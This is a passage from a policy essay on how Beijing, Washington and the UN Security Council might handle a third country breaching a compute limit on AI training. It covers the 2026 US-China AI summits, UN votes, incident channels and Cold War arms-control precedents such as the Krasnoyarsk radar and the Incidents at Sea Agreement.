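Beijing and Washington would agree more easily about a third country like X, since neither would want a dangerous project that it did not control. Michael Jinghan Zeng, a professor in Hong Kong, saw "a kind of shared concern" in both capitals about an AI race that could run out of control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

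Beijing and Washington would find it awkward, however, to call X's run a threat to the peace. American companies have trained models with far more than the 10^25 operations in that run, and leading Chinese companies have probably passed that figure too, yet neither government has called those runs a threat. They could condemn X convincingly only if they had already accepted the same limit for their own companies.

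This partly supports the hopeful reading of China's stance. A limit as strict as the one in MIRI's draft treaty would cost both countries' AI industries so much that neither would be likely to sign unless it believed in the danger. If both signed, much of the argument over Article 39 would be settled before X broke the rule. But China might also sign to slow down the United States, in which case its signature would be little evidence of how much it feared X.

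### Washington's objection to the UN

The United States has openly and consistently opposed UN control of AI. It rejected centralised control in the Council debate of September 2025, and in February 2026 it voted against appointing the members of the UN's Scientific Panel, a purely advisory body. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, with China in favour and only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

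American diplomats had by then heard the case for treating advanced AI as a threat. In the 2025 debate, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Council that AI could come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", according to the United Nations transcript. He added that governments that did not trust each other would need technology to verify their agreements, as they had for nuclear weapons.

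President Trump became more open to AI guardrails during autumn 2026 but still opposed global rules. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day he said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as quoted by jacquesthibs. Trump is apparently willing to restrain AI by agreement with Xi, but not through a world body.

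The United States might still allow a finding against X. Washington distinguishes between UN rules for AI and UN sanctions on governments it considers dangerous, and in the same September it asked the Council to keep monitoring sanctions on Iran. Trump has also been open to international verification in another field. In September 2025 he told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. If X were Iran or North Korea, American diplomats could present the training run as a weapons problem and vote for the chip ban without endorsing UN governance of AI.

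The American objection would matter before a case reached the Council. If the United States stays out of any UN treaty on AI, there may be no agreed limit for X to break and no agency to report the breach.

### What the 2026 summits produced

Beijing and Washington have talked about AI mostly with each other. Talks in Geneva in 2024 stalled because the delegations' political and technical officials did not match, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Later that year, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed in 2026.

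| Date in 2026 | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May | Trump's visit to Beijing | Discussion of "guardrails" |
| September | Trade consultations in the United States | First AI dialogue under the trade talks |
| 23–25 September | Xi's visit to Washington | A standing AI Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November | Xi and Trump in Shenzhen | Humans to stay involved in military decisions, by the American account |
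| Mid-December | G20 summit in Miami | Not yet held |

In May, Bessent said Washington was discussing guardrails because China had "a very advanced AI industry", though one substantially behind America's, according to The Star's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026). The two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade talks were an unusual setting for discussing safety, and they meant each side could exchange concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs.

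The Washington summit produced the most definite results. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to set up a China-US AI Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both governments' texts, which announced these measures in almost the same words, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

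Neither government's statement defines an incident, limits training or gives either side a right to information. An exchange of views falls well short of a process for judging compliance, and there is not yet an agreed rule to comply with. The Dialogue was next due to meet in November, but neither government appears to have announced that it met.

When the two leaders met that month, Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent later said that one of the trip's major achievements was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions. The Chinese account does not mention this agreement, so it is hard to know how firmly Beijing considers itself committed to it.

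Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Analysts expected the restrictions to strain a fragile détente, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). The restrictions also give Beijing a reason to suspect that US warnings about AI are partly motivated by competition.

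### Handling a breach without the Council

If inspectors reported X, Beijing and Washington would probably talk before anyone drafted a resolution. Either could veto the other's text, so there would be little point in voting on a draft they had not both accepted. They settled the 2017 sanctions on North Korea in much the same way. China might first press X privately to stop, and American officials might hold back a draft while it tried. If this failed, the Council could give legal force to whatever the two had agreed. Their talks would then speed up Council enforcement instead of replacing it, though other governments might object to being handed a finished deal. China would find that objection hard to answer because it has insisted that all countries should decide on AI together.

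A complaint against China or the United States would very likely stay between them. The United States and the Soviet Union handled complaints about arms treaties this way, discussing them privately in a Standing Consultative Commission from the early 1970s. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which Washington considered a breach of the treaty limiting missile defences. Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down, without the Security Council imposing any measures. Private diplomacy worked, but it took six years, and a laboratory could train several generations of AI models in that time.

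In the Asia Society report, Graylin relayed another Cold War model from a session in Shanghai, the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and safe distances and met every year to review close encounters, with no court to enforce the rules. An AI version could define what counts as an incident, how serious it must be before one side notifies the other, and what the notice should contain. The new incident channel will need all three to be useful.

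A crisis channel between Beijing and Washington will work only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which suggests they still see a gap in how they communicate during crises.

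China still regards the UN as the main channel, and foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the talks with Washington an important pathway alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### An offer that nobody has tested

Beijing risks little by supporting UN governance of AI while the United States opposes it. A UN agency could not inspect most of the world's leading laboratories without American consent, and the Council could not penalise anyone if the United States vetoed it. While Washington refuses to discuss such a system, nobody will press China on which data centres it would open to inspectors, or on whether it would let an agency report a Chinese company to the Council. China can gain goodwill from developing countries while the United States takes the blame for the lack of an agreement.

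This argument holds even if China is sincere. A government that expected the United States to reject UN enforcement could make the same speeches whether it wanted that enforcement or dreaded it.

The treaty banning nuclear tests shows how long support of this kind can go untested. China signed it in 1996 and says it supports it, but has not ratified it. Neither has the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999, and the treaty cannot enter into force until both do. China's position in the negotiations was more revealing than its speeches. It wanted any inspection of a suspected test site to require approval by two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, or 34 votes. It eventually settled with the United States on 30, still more than the 26 needed for a simple majority. There has not yet been a similar negotiation with China over inspections of data centres.

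But American opposition does not explain why China has written so little. China could publish its own draft treaty, as it did with Russia in 2008 when they proposed a ban on placing weapons in outer space, another subject Washington did not want to negotiate. They revised that draft in 2014 despite American objections, including that it had no system for verifying compliance. On AI, China has proposed no inspection rules, referral clause or penalties. It could ask for negotiations in the General Assembly at any time, since the United States has no veto there.

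Defenders of Beijing can reply that it makes little sense to draft inspection rules for a treaty that the leading AI power refuses to join, and that a government weakens its position by announcing concessions early. The Chinese contacts whom Graylin met in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement, a reasonable doubt after the American withdrawal from the Iran deal. Several suggested, without prompting, an international standard for evaluating AI safety, modelled on the IAEA and possibly linked to the UN. This is the closest thing to a Chinese offer so far, but it came from individuals rather than the government, and it dealt with how to test models, not what to do about a state that broke the rules.

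Some Americans think any such offer would be empty. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicted that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommended a narrow dialogue backed by maximum pressure through export controls. If McGuire is right about Beijing, an American proposal for mutual inspection would expose the bluff while requiring little of Washington, which is a reason to make one. But under the recommended pressure, China could cite the chip controls as its reason for refusing, and outsiders would not know whether it would have accepted without them.

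The AI Dialogue would be a convenient place for American officials to ask whether China would admit inspectors to its largest data centres if the United States did the same, and whether it would let the inspectors report their findings to the Council. Washington would first have to be ready to open American data centres, and Trump has shown no sign of wanting that.
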